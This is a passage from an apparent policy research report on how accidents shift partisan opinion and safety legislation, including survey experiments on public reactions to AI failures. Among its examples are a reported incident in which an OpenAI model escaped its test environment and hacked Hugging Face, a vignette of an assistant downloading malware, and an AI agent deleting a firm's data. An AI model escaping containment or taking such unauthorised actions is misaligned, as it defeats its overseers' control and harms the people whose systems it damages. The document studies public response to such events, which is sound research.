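From February to June, support fell by 27 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans, so the gap grew by 16 points. Measured from April 2009, the gap grew by only 4 points. Republican support had already dropped by 14 points between April 2009 and February, before the spill, and the February figure may have been low partly by chance. Pew put the margin of error in its May poll at 7.5 points for Republicans and 7 for Democrats, so the margin for the gap between them was about 10 points. The spill may well have widened the gap, but we can't tell from these polls by how much.

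Support for drilling fell first among Democrats and independents. By early May it had dropped 13 points in each group but had not changed among Republicans. Republican support then fell by 13 points in six weeks as the oil kept flowing. By June all three groups supported drilling less than they had in February, though they differed in how quickly and how far their support fell.

The gap kept growing long after the spill. By 2025 it was 52 points, according to Pew Research Center, although Pew had changed its methods and now counted independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. No comparable American spill happened in between, so most of the widening must have had other causes.

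Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more about blaming the government than about blaming BP. In May 2010, 59% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats rated BP's response to the spill as only fair or poor, while 71% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats rated the federal government's response that way. In June, the Marist Poll (2010) found that 83% of registered voters disapproved of BP's handling of the spill, with broad agreement across parties, but the parties were divided over the government's temporary ban on drilling.

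After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, 84% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans said that President Bush could have done more. In 2010 the party difference was reversed, and 32% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans said the same of President Obama. People evidently judged the government's response partly by which party held the White House.

Pew also asked a question closer to safety rules, whether the country needed stricter laws and regulations to protect the environment. In June 2010, at the height of the spill, 81% agreed, compared with 83% a year earlier. Agreement was 95% among Democrats and 69% among Republicans, both little changed. In 1992 the figures had been 93% and 86%. The gap had grown from 7 points to 26 over eighteen years, but it barely changed during the spill. Support among Democrats was already too high to rise much, but nearly a third of Republicans could still have come to agree.

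### Nuclear power: an old gap that Fukushima barely touched

Republicans have usually favoured nuclear power more than Democrats since Gallup's series began in 1994. The series started too late to show whether Three Mile Island or Chernobyl opened the gap, but it can be used to test whether the gap changed after Fukushima and to compare any change with those in years without a major accident.

The Gallup figures below come from *Support for Nuclear Energy Inches Up to New High* for 2009, *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* (2016) for 2015 and 2016, *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy* for 2022, and other Gallup reports. A blog post, *Support for nuclear* (2012), gives the party figures for 2012, which include independents who lean toward a party. The last Pew row comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

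| Question and poll | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Using nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup)* | | | |
| March 2009 | 71 | 52 | 19 |
| March 2012 | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| March 2015 | 68 | 42 | 26 |
| March 2016 | 53 | 34 | 19 |
| March 2019 | 65 | 42 | 23 |
| March 2022 | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| March 2025 | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| *Increased use of nuclear power (Pew)* | | | |
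| October 2010 | 57 | 36 | 21 |
| March 2011, days after Fukushima | 49 | 31 | 18 |
| March 2012 | 54 | 37 | 17 |
| *Other questions* | | | |
| More nuclear plants (Pew, 2025) | 69 | 52 | 17 |
| Government should encourage it (Pew, 2026) | 54 | 38 | 16 |
| More emphasis on it (Gallup, 2026) | 52 | 42 | 10 |

After Fukushima, support for nuclear power fell by 8 points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats. The gap between the parties shrank slightly, but the change could easily be due to chance. A month later, ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) found that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed building more plants. Between 2015 and 2016, when energy was cheap and no major accident happened, support fell by 15 points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats.

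The gap has not followed a clear path since then. Pew found that support for more nuclear plants rose by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2020 and 2025, so the gap barely changed. When Gallup asked about using nuclear power, Republican support rose by 12 points in the two years to 2025 and the gap reached 28 points. Gallup's 2026 poll nevertheless found the parties closer on nuclear power than on any of five other energy sources.

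Party alone does not explain most of public opinion on nuclear power, although De Kirby and Nordhaus describe that opinion as mostly a proxy for partisan, ideological and cultural identities. In Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012), 72% of men and 42% of women were in favour, twice the gap between the parties. Pew found the same 30-point gap between men and women in 2025, and men were more favourable than women within both parties.

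### How leaders' signals spread

The standard explanation of why some events divide the public comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people have no fixed opinion on most policies. They absorb arguments from politicians and the news, and when a pollster calls they answer from whatever comes to mind. A message changes someone's view only if the person both hears it and accepts it:

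P(change) = P(hear) × P(accept, having heard)

People who follow politics closely hear far more political messages. They are also better at recognising which side a message comes from, which helps them reject messages from the other side.

People who follow politics closely are the most likely to agree when party leaders agree and to divide by party when leaders split, because they hear more of what leaders say. Suppose that after an AI accident 90% of attentive people and 10% of inattentive people hear what politicians say about it. If leaders of both parties call for stricter rules and persuade 20% of those who hear them, 18% of attentive people and 2% of inattentive people move towards stricter rules, whichever party they support. If the leaders split instead, listeners might have a 20% chance of accepting their own party's message and a 5% chance of accepting the other's. Attentive people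 would then move a net 13.5 points towards their own party's position, opening a new gap of 27 points between the parties' supporters. Among inattentive people, the new gap would be only 3 points.

Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most American leaders backed the war, support was highest among attentive people, including liberals. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals and conservatives were much further apart than inattentive ones.

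Pew's Fukushima polls fit the first half of this pattern. Support for more nuclear power fell by 13 points among college graduates, who tend to follow the news more closely, but hardly changed among people with no more than a high school education. Obama and most Republican leaders backed new reactors before and after the accident, so the parties were not sending opposite signals. But the graduates moved against the position leaders of both parties held. They were probably reacting to the news itself, which fits Zaller's model only if journalists and scientists also count as sources of signals.

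Politicians may adopt views their supporters already hold, so experiments give better evidence that party cues cause opinions. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, tested this with offshore drilling. They varied the strength of the arguments participants read for and against drilling, and the information participants received about the parties' positions. When the parties seemed only moderately divided, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinion.

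The public can also divide over a technology without politicians encouraging it. Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, asked Americans about a technology most knew little about. People with different cultural outlooks had similar views until they read a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits. Among those who read it, people who favoured free markets saw more benefit and egalitarians saw more risk.

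Real politicians often have less influence than such experiments suggest. In early 2010 Obama announced loan guarantees for the first new American reactors in three decades. Gallup's *U.S. Support for Nuclear Power Climbs to New High of 62%* (2010) found that 51% of Democrats favoured nuclear power, compared with 52% the year before. Environmental groups that Democrats trusted had long opposed it, so his supporters were getting conflicting messages. PsyPost's *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* reports research in which changing how lawmakers discussed shootings had little effect on voters' views of gun laws. Cues seem to matter most when people have not yet made up their minds.

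### Covid-19: a divide within weeks

Americans had no established party positions on pandemics at the start of 2020, but by late March Republicans and Democrats differed in their behavior and in the policies they supported. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, Health Behavior, and Policy Attitudes in the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 3,000 Americans between 20 and 23 March, about a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. Republicans were less worried than Democrats and less likely to follow official health advice. But they were more likely to support restrictions on trade and on movement across borders, so the parties disagreed about which rules to adopt as well as how many.

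Trump had played down the danger for weeks while leading Democrats stressed it, as Zaller's model would require. Democrats were also more likely to live in the large cities that the virus reached first, which may explain part of the difference.

Canada faced the same virus in the same weeks as the United States. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley et al., 2020) found no member of parliament from any party playing down the pandemic that spring, and little sign of a party divide in the public's attitudes or behaviour. The agreement was temporary, and vaccine mandates later became a party issue in Canada too. Still, the pandemic divided the American public almost at once while Canadians stayed united for months, so the danger did not automatically cause the divide.

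### The dispute over mass shootings

Researchers can study mass shootings to see how a shock affects a public that is already deeply divided. The United States had about eight a year between 2014 and 2023, which gives researchers many more cases than nuclear accidents do. They disagree about the result, even when they use the same data.

Newman and Hartman, in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, matched the locations of shootings with large national surveys. In both parties, people who lived closer to a shooting were more likely to want stricter gun control. The effect also depended on how recent, how deadly and how frequent the shootings were. But people who live near shootings may differ from others in ways that a single survey misses, so Newman and Hartman also used a panel survey.

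David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed the question and reached a different answer. As Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019) describes it, Democrats moved towards stricter laws after a shooting and Republicans towards looser ones, with no net change. A simplified version of a panel model makes the disagreement precise:

change in support = *a* + *b* × *N* + *c* × (*N* × *R*)

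Newman and Hartman, and later Barney and Schaffner, studied how support for stricter gun control changed when a shooting happened near a respondent between two interviews. Both teams found that support rose among Democrats. Newman and Hartman found about the same effect among Republicans, while Barney and Schaffner found that Republicans' support fell.

Part of the dispute is over how to account for people who had already lived near a shooting when they were first interviewed. If that shooting had changed their minds, a later one might have no further effect, and the panel would understate the effect of shootings. Barney and Schaffner controlled for shootings in the previous ten years. In a reply, Newman and Hartman accounted for earlier exposure differently and reanalysed two panels, one with interviews in 2010 and 2012 and another that added 2014. They found that people within 100 miles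 of a shooting were more likely to support gun control, and that their original conclusions held "on the whole".

The effect on Republicans is probably small if reasonable choices about how to account for earlier exposure can change its sign. The finding for Democrats is more secure. Neither team measured the full national effect, because the comparison group is people who live far from a shooting, and they also see it on television. This limitation would matter even more for an AI accident, which might have no location.

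School shootings may be an exception to the party pattern. They appear to raise support for stricter gun permits among both Republicans and Democrats, while other mass shootings appear to raise it only among Democrats.

### When an accident stays non-partisan

Of the conditions that might keep an accident from dividing the public by party, agreement among party leaders has the best evidence. Fukushima shifted the views of American Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts while leaders of both parties backed nuclear power, and Canada stayed united in the first months of Covid-19. These are only two cases, and Fukushima was a foreign accident that gave American politicians little to fight about. Canadian unity later broke down over mandates, which suggests that agreement about a danger is easier to keep than agreement about burdensome rules.

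An accident is also less likely to divide the public by party if people can blame a company. During the BP oil spill, Republicans and Democrats judged BP similarly but disagreed about the president. The evidence comes mainly from this one company, although opinion of the president also split by party after Hurricane Katrina, when the other party held the White House. An AI company's failure would be more likely to divide people if the government had approved the system or was using it, because criticizing the system would then also mean criticizing the administration.

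Who the victims are may affect whether an accident divides the public by party, as school shootings suggest. Children are hard to assign to a political side, so an accident that harmed them might persuade people who would otherwise follow their party. But school shootings also receive unusually heavy coverage, which may explain some of the public response, and no comparable evidence exists for a technological accident.

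The lack of an earlier party divide does little to prevent one later. The partisan gap was 21 points on nuclear power in October 2010 and 20 points on drilling in February 2010, yet the parties moved together after Fukushima and by different amounts after the Gulf spill. Covid-19 began with no established partisan gap and divided Americans within weeks. If an AI accident happens before most voters have settled views on AI, their views will be easier to change, and party leaders will be as likely to change them as the accident is.

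## Survey experiments on AI failures

Survey experiments can test how reading about an AI accident changes people's opinions, at least in the few minutes after they read about it. Polls taken before and after a real accident can't isolate its effect, because they don't show what people would have thought without it. In an experiment, researchers randomly split a sample into groups, give each group a different story, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the split is random, the groups should be similar in age, party and earlier opinions, so researchers can attribute any difference in answers that is too large to be sampling error to the stories.

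The effect that a survey experiment measures depends on what the comparison group reads. People who read that an AI system gave patients the wrong doses may turn against AI because of the error, or simply because they had not realised that pharmacies use AI. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), each participant read one of 24 scenarios in one of two versions. One version described only how people use an AI tool, and the other added a failure, so comparing responses to the two versions isolates the effect of the failure.

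An ordinary survey can't show what causes people to support AI rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements was strongly associated with what people thought of the EU's planned AI rules. But those opinions weren't randomly assigned, so people who find the rules too weak may differ from everyone else in many other ways.

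There is little evidence on whether AI failures change support for safety rules, and most of it comes from weaker study designs. Some experiments vary an AI failure and measure people's opinions of AI, while others vary the rules and measure which ones people prefer.

### Whether distrust spreads to other AI systems

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, gave 684 Americans a story about an office assistant called Ezal, described to some as a human and to others as an AI. In one version, Ezal downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for late work, and colleagues get into trouble. In the other, Ezal downloads ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Ezal and others were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law.

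| Rated group | After the ordinary story | After the misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs in general (Ezal is an AI) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (Ezal is a human) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

One AI's misconduct made people think worse of all AIs, while one human's misconduct had no detectable effect on their view of humanity. The "double standard" in the paper's title refers to this difference in how opinions changed. Even after reading about the misconduct, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans. Their expectation that AIs would do good things changed much less, falling from 4.95 to 4.73.

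An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 720 people, used narrower groups. Misconduct by a chatbot raised expected wrongdoing by chatbot assistants by 1.19 points, while misconduct by a human personal assistant raised expected wrongdoing by human personal assistants by 0.82 points. The difference could be due to chance. Distrust therefore also spreads between humans who do the same job. Part of the double standard may exist because people have a lifetime of evidence about humanity, so one story hardly changes what they expect of humans in general.

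Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found a similar result in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. People generalised more broadly from the failure of an AI system used by government than from a human's failure. The researchers think this is because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. If this holds outside the laboratory, a careful AI company would have reason to fear its competitors' accidents, and perhaps to want rules that bind those competitors.

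### From scale points to percentages

Experiments usually report averages on a scale, while politicians read percentages. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, one can be converted into the other:

share above a cut-off = Φ((mean − cut-off) ÷ SD)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The standard deviation is the standard error times the square root of the group's size. For people who read about Ezal the AI, it is 0.09 × √183 = 1.22 after the ordinary story and 0.11 × √179 = 1.47 after the misconduct story.

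If the answers formed a bell curve, 11% of people would rate AIs above the scale's midpoint of 4 for likely wrongdoing after the ordinary story ((2.51 − 4) ÷ 1.22 = −1.22), and 40% would after the misconduct ((3.61 − 4) ÷ 1.47 = −0.265). The shift of 1.1 points is therefore equivalent to almost 30 more people in every 100 rating AIs above the midpoint. This figure is rough because the answers probably did not form a perfect bell curve.

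A story about an AI failure would probably change support for rules less than it changes opinions of AI, since thinking worse of AI is only one step towards wanting a law. Suppose the story raises average support for a rule by 0.3 points on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. If half the public already favoured the rule, support would rise from 50% to about 58%. But Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in June 2026 that 89% already favoured making AI companies publish their safety-test results. The same story would raise that figure only to about 92%.

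An experiment with about 180 people in each group, like the Ezal experiment, could fail to detect even the 8-point rise, because two percentages near 50% can differ by 10 points through chance alone in groups of that size.

### Blaming the machine, its user or its maker

Whom people blame for an accident probably affects which rules they want. Someone who blames a careless user may want training or licences for users, and someone who blames the maker may want testing or liability.

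Experiments on self-driving cars have produced different results on whether people blame the machine more than a human driver. Manoli and colleagues describe one by Hong in which 248 people read about crashes caused by a human driver or a self-driving car. Participants blamed the self-driving car more, especially when the victim died. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite a similar result from Franklin and colleagues. They also cite Awad and colleagues, who studied cars in which a human and a machine share the driving and found that people blamed the machine less when both made mistakes. These results may be compatible, because a human who could have intervened is an obvious person to blame.

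*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises two further studies that support that reading. Zhai and colleagues found that people hold the human less responsible as the car becomes more automated, partly because the human seems to have less control. Li and colleagues found that people hold the manufacturer and the government more responsible for a self-driving car's crash than for a human driver's. The finding about government matters most here, because people who think the state should have prevented a crash are close to asking it for rules.

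Nguyen and colleagues studied chatbots and AI agents instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a voice-cloning scam and an AI agent that deletes a firm's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked for a new division. Three participants who had first given identical answers about a leaked manuscript now divided the fault differently from one another.

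| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The last | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

One of them moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Another scaled up everybody's fault in proportion, and the last let the company off and blamed the victim and the user more. In 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received noticeably more fault than before. In 27%, the increase was more than proportional.

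Everyone in this part of the study got the same explanation, so there was no comparison group. People asked twice to divide up fault rarely give exactly the same numbers, and Nguyen and colleagues counted even changes of little more than a point, so some of the changes are probably noise. Still, the results don't support the assumption that anger at an AI system automatically becomes anger at the company behind it.

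### Warnings compared with real examples

The wording of a message about AI can change support for the technology even without an accident. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read a message presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. That was before most people had used a chatbot, and views may be harder to change now.

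Experts seem less likely to change their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article and found no clear effect on their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar contrast among 89 people at a Harvard talk on human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The event had no control group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual. But the pattern matches the evidence that nuclear accidents mostly change the minds of people with weak views.

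The closest thing to a test of a real AI accident comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. In July 2026, participants heard warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to both groups.

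The comparison is suggestive, but it is not an experiment. Engagious was looking for an effective message in favour of safety rules, and at the same time it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, any of which could have helped.

Engagious also reports that participants in the July round supported all six proposed measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes the persuasion less important for policy, since the hacking story changed what people feared more clearly than which rules they would accept. In both rounds, conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general.

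### Which kinds of rule people prefer

Governments learn very little by asking people whether they want safe AI, since nearly everyone does. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead made people choose between proposals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries using a conjoint experiment, in which people compare packages of features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

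A computer combined these features at random, so safety proposals came from governments as often as from firms, and any extra popularity they had must be due to their aim. Safety proposals won roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Respondents also preferred proposals from governments and proposals for international rules, but by only about 3 points each.

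The 12-point gap understates people's preference for safety over innovation when the two aims competed directly. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls the averages towards 50%. Dividing 12 by the remaining 57% gives a gap of 21 points, so respondents preferred safety by roughly 60% to 40% when they had to choose between the two. This majority is clear but much smaller than the 89% who favoured publishing test results in a question that mentioned no competing goal.

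| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Strong preference | Governments | International |
| United States | Strong preference | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker preference | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Weaker preference | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest preference | No clear preference | International |
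| China | Not statistically clear | Governments | National |

People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ. An accident that made AI look riskier might therefore strengthen the preference for safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how risky AI seemed, so their data can't show that alarming people would have this effect. The proposals were also too broad to show whether people would rather have licensing, liability or shutdown powers.

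### What the experiments leave out

An experiment makes people focus on a story they might never have noticed. Most participants in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident beforehand, and many were horrified when they learned of it. If a story raises support for a rule by 8 points among those who read it, but only a quarter of the public hears about it, national support rises by 2 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Even people who are paid to read a story sometimes misunderstand it. Manoli and colleagues excluded nearly a fifth of their recruits, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

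Participants also seldom hear from the other side. After a real accident, the company would defend its system, much as the American nuclear industry defended its reactors after Chernobyl. Politicians would comment too, and experiments on party cues show how much their comments can affect opinion. Engagious tested an optimistic script, which participants found weak, but it promised medical and economic miracles rather than answering a specific accusation.

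Most of these studies measured opinion once, right after the story. Manoli and colleagues leave a follow-up weeks or months later to future work, so it is unknown how long their effect lasts. Brief exposure could also make the measured effect smaller than that of a real accident. One paragraph about a misbehaving assistant cannot reproduce the experience of following a disaster like the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which lasted almost three months.

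### Agreement and conflict with past accidents

Both the experiments and the historical polls show that people can want a technology and still want it under tighter control. After Three Mile Island, most Americans favoured stricter supervision of nuclear plants but not closing them all. In the seven-country study, even proposals meant to promote innovation got average ratings above the midpoint.

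Evidence from past accidents and Hong's experiment seem to conflict over deaths. The number of deaths predicted changes in opinion poorly across past accidents, but a death increased blame in the experiment. Hong could change the outcome of an otherwise similar crash, while real accidents differ in many ways at once. A death may make people judge any given accident more harshly and still matter less than what the accident suggests about the future. Hong's result also concerns blame for one crash, which is different from support for the technology.

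The conflict over how far distrust spreads is harder to resolve. In the experiments, one AI's failure made people think worse of AIs in general. Yet Americans blamed BP for its oil spill without turning against drilling for long, and drivers have come to distinguish driver assistance from full automation. Familiarity may explain the difference. In 2024, Manoli and colleagues suggested that people lack the experience to tell one kind of AI from another. By June 2026, almost half of American adults had used an AI chatbot, according to Nguyen and colleagues. People who use several AI products may now distinguish between them, as drivers do, and repeating the Ezal experiment could test this cheaply.

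The Cruise accident is the hardest case for predicting public opinion from these experiments. Hong's participants would presumably have blamed the car, but AAA's next poll showed no rise in fear of self-driving cars.

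## How often accidents have produced new safety laws

Governments were passing safety laws after accidents long before public opinion polls existed. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists examples from the nineteenth century (mining disasters, railway crashes and cholera epidemics) and the twentieth (unsafe drugs, London's "killer fogs" and chemical plant explosions). The list can't show how often accidents lead to laws, because it leaves out accidents that changed nothing. Wiener (2014) says that crises "sometimes" spur regulatory change.

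### Counting what follows a disaster

To estimate how often accidents lead to new laws, researchers also need cases in which no law followed. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) includes many such cases. It compares gun laws in American states before and after they had mass shootings with gun laws in all the other states. Poliquin writes that the data cover 1990 to 2014 and include more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 laws.

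State legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a shooting. The average state considered about 16 bills a year (20,000 ÷ 50 states ÷ 25 years), so the increase was about 2.4 bills. States usually passed 16% of their bills, or two or three a year. If the extra bills passed at the same rate, they would produce about two extra laws for every five shootings.

The laws that did pass often loosened gun restrictions. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of such laws doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on laws passed by Democratic legislatures. This suggests that an accident can help whichever proposals a legislature's majority already likes. After an AI accident, these might include legal protection for AI companies.

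The evidence from natural disasters is little more encouraging. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries that rated their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities in a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. About three quarters of the countries reported better scores in 2011–2015 than in 2007–2011. But countries whose disasters in the earlier period had been unusually frequent or severe improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both suffered far more disaster deaths than their long-term averages, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

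The study could have missed some real reforms, because a government that has just lived through a disaster may judge its own preparations more harshly. It could also have missed quick reforms, since a law passed soon after a flood in 2008 would raise a country's starting score as well as its final one.

Birkland compared disasters and found that the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation, while Three Mile Island had less concrete results. He links the difference partly to visibility, since people could see oil on the beaches but not a small release of radiation. Agencies and laws already covered every kind of disaster he studied, so his comparison is less informative about a technology that has no regulator yet.

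### How long the laws took

The table gives nine legal responses to eight well-known failures, because both Germany and Japan passed laws after Fukushima. It ends with two more failures after which Congress passed no major law. For thalidomide, time is counted from when the story reached the front page of an American newspaper.

| Failure | Date | Main legal response | Date | Months | Was a proposal ready? |
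|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide (US) | Oct 1937 | Companies must show that new drugs are safe | June 1938 | 8 | Yes, stalled bills |
| Thalidomide (US) | July 1962 | Companies must show that new drugs work | Oct 1962 | 3 | Yes, a stalled bill |
| Three Mile Island (US) | Mar 1979 | Emergency plans required for reactor licences | Aug 1980 | 17 | In part |
| Bhopal (US response) | Dec 1984 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | Oct 1986 | 22 | State laws only |
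| Exxon Valdez (US) | Mar 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | Aug 1990 | 17 | Yes, stalled bills |
| Deepwater Horizon (US) | Apr 2010 | Split of the offshore drilling regulator | Oct 2011 | 17 | No |
| Fukushima (Germany) | Mar 2011 | Law closing all reactors by the end of 2022 | Aug 2011 | 5 | Yes, an earlier law |
| Fukushima (Japan) | Mar 2011 | Law creating an independent regulator | June 2012 | 15 | Foreign models only |
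| Boeing 737 MAX (US) | Oct 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | Dec 2020 | 26 | No |
| Equifax breach (US) | Sept 2017 | No general data-security law | – | – | Yes, stalled bills |
| CrowdStrike outage (US) | July 2024 | None | – | – | No |

The median time for the nine responses was 17 months. These accidents are famous partly because governments responded to them, so the table can't show how likely an accident is to produce a law. It is more useful for showing how preparation affects speed. The four responses that revived an existing national bill or law took 3, 5, 8 and 17 months, while the other five took 15 to 26. Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts this pattern, although nine hand-picked cases can't prove the theory.

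Balleisen also lists previously blocked reforms first among the conditions for significant rather than cosmetic change. His other conditions include severe harm, clear villains and victims, a sense that the same thing could happen "to us", a persuasive story about the cause, and repeated crises. He warns that the full process often takes a decade or more because officials have to work out what went wrong and then write detailed rules.

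### How a stalled bill used thalidomide

In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry because he thought its prices were too high. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the historian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how the hearings moved beyond prices. A former company executive told the hearings that some heavily advertised drugs did not work. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked.

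That earlier law also followed an accident. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a useful drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and 105 people died, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The company had not tested the mixture's safety, and no rule required it to. Bills that had been stuck in Congress then moved quickly.

Kefauver introduced his own bill in April 1961. It covered the effectiveness of drugs, but its most controversial parts concerned patents. MDedge reports that his draft would have denied a patent to a modified drug unless it worked significantly better than the original. The draft would also have let anyone make a patented drug after three years in return for royalties. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of Kefauver's own party opposed the bill.

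The Kennedy administration was busy with other legislation rather than hostile to Kefauver's drug bill. In the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), the official who handled the health department's legislation recalls spending up to 17 hours a day on schools and on health insurance for older people. He ranked the dispute over drug patents as "problem number 37". In September 1961 his department told Kefauver's committee that it supported the bill's aims but not the bill itself.

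Doctors in more than 40 countries prescribed thalidomide, a German sedative that also seemed to relieve morning sickness. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug, despite heavy pressure from the company. Late in 1961, a doctor in Germany and another in Australia independently linked it to severe birth defects, and sales in Germany stopped at once. Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide.

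For more than six months this had almost no effect in Washington. In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen affected children in Europe, described the disaster to Congress. The press ran a couple of reports and lost interest. In June the industry was still testifying against the bill. The Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes* records Theodore Klumpp of the manufacturers' association warning against letting a central authority settle medical disagreements "as they are under a totalitarian system".

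Kefauver and his staff then leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. The front-page article, which called her the "Heroine of FDA", ran on 15 July 1962, according to Capital & Main. Within days the national and foreign press were covering the story widely. On 3 August, Kennedy sent the committee amendments to strengthen the bill and urged it to adopt them (Kennedy, 1962, *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

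That month Kennedy also warned Americans they might still have thalidomide at home. The company had handed it out for testing to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. The FDA had assumed a few dozen doctors were involved. About 17 affected babies were born in the United States, roughly 10 because of these supposed tests.

The House approved the final text by 347 to 0 on 4 October, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article and almost eighteen months after Kefauver had introduced the bill. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) credited the national shock over thalidomide, not Kefauver's hearings. Congress would probably have passed nothing without that shock, according to the introduction to Cohen's interview. But the hearings had already produced a bill for Congress to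 amend.

Kefauver lost most of what he had originally wanted. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The requirement to prove effectiveness survived, along with stricter control of drug trials, informed consent for patients, and regular factory inspections. Congress also ended automatic approval for drugs the FDA had not acted on within 60 days.

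The law's most important provision, which required proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Kelsey had already kept it off the American market under the existing safety law. The new controls on drug trials did address what had gone wrong in America. The rest of the law mostly dealt with problems Kefauver had found before he heard of thalidomide.

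### What Three Mile Island changed without a major new law

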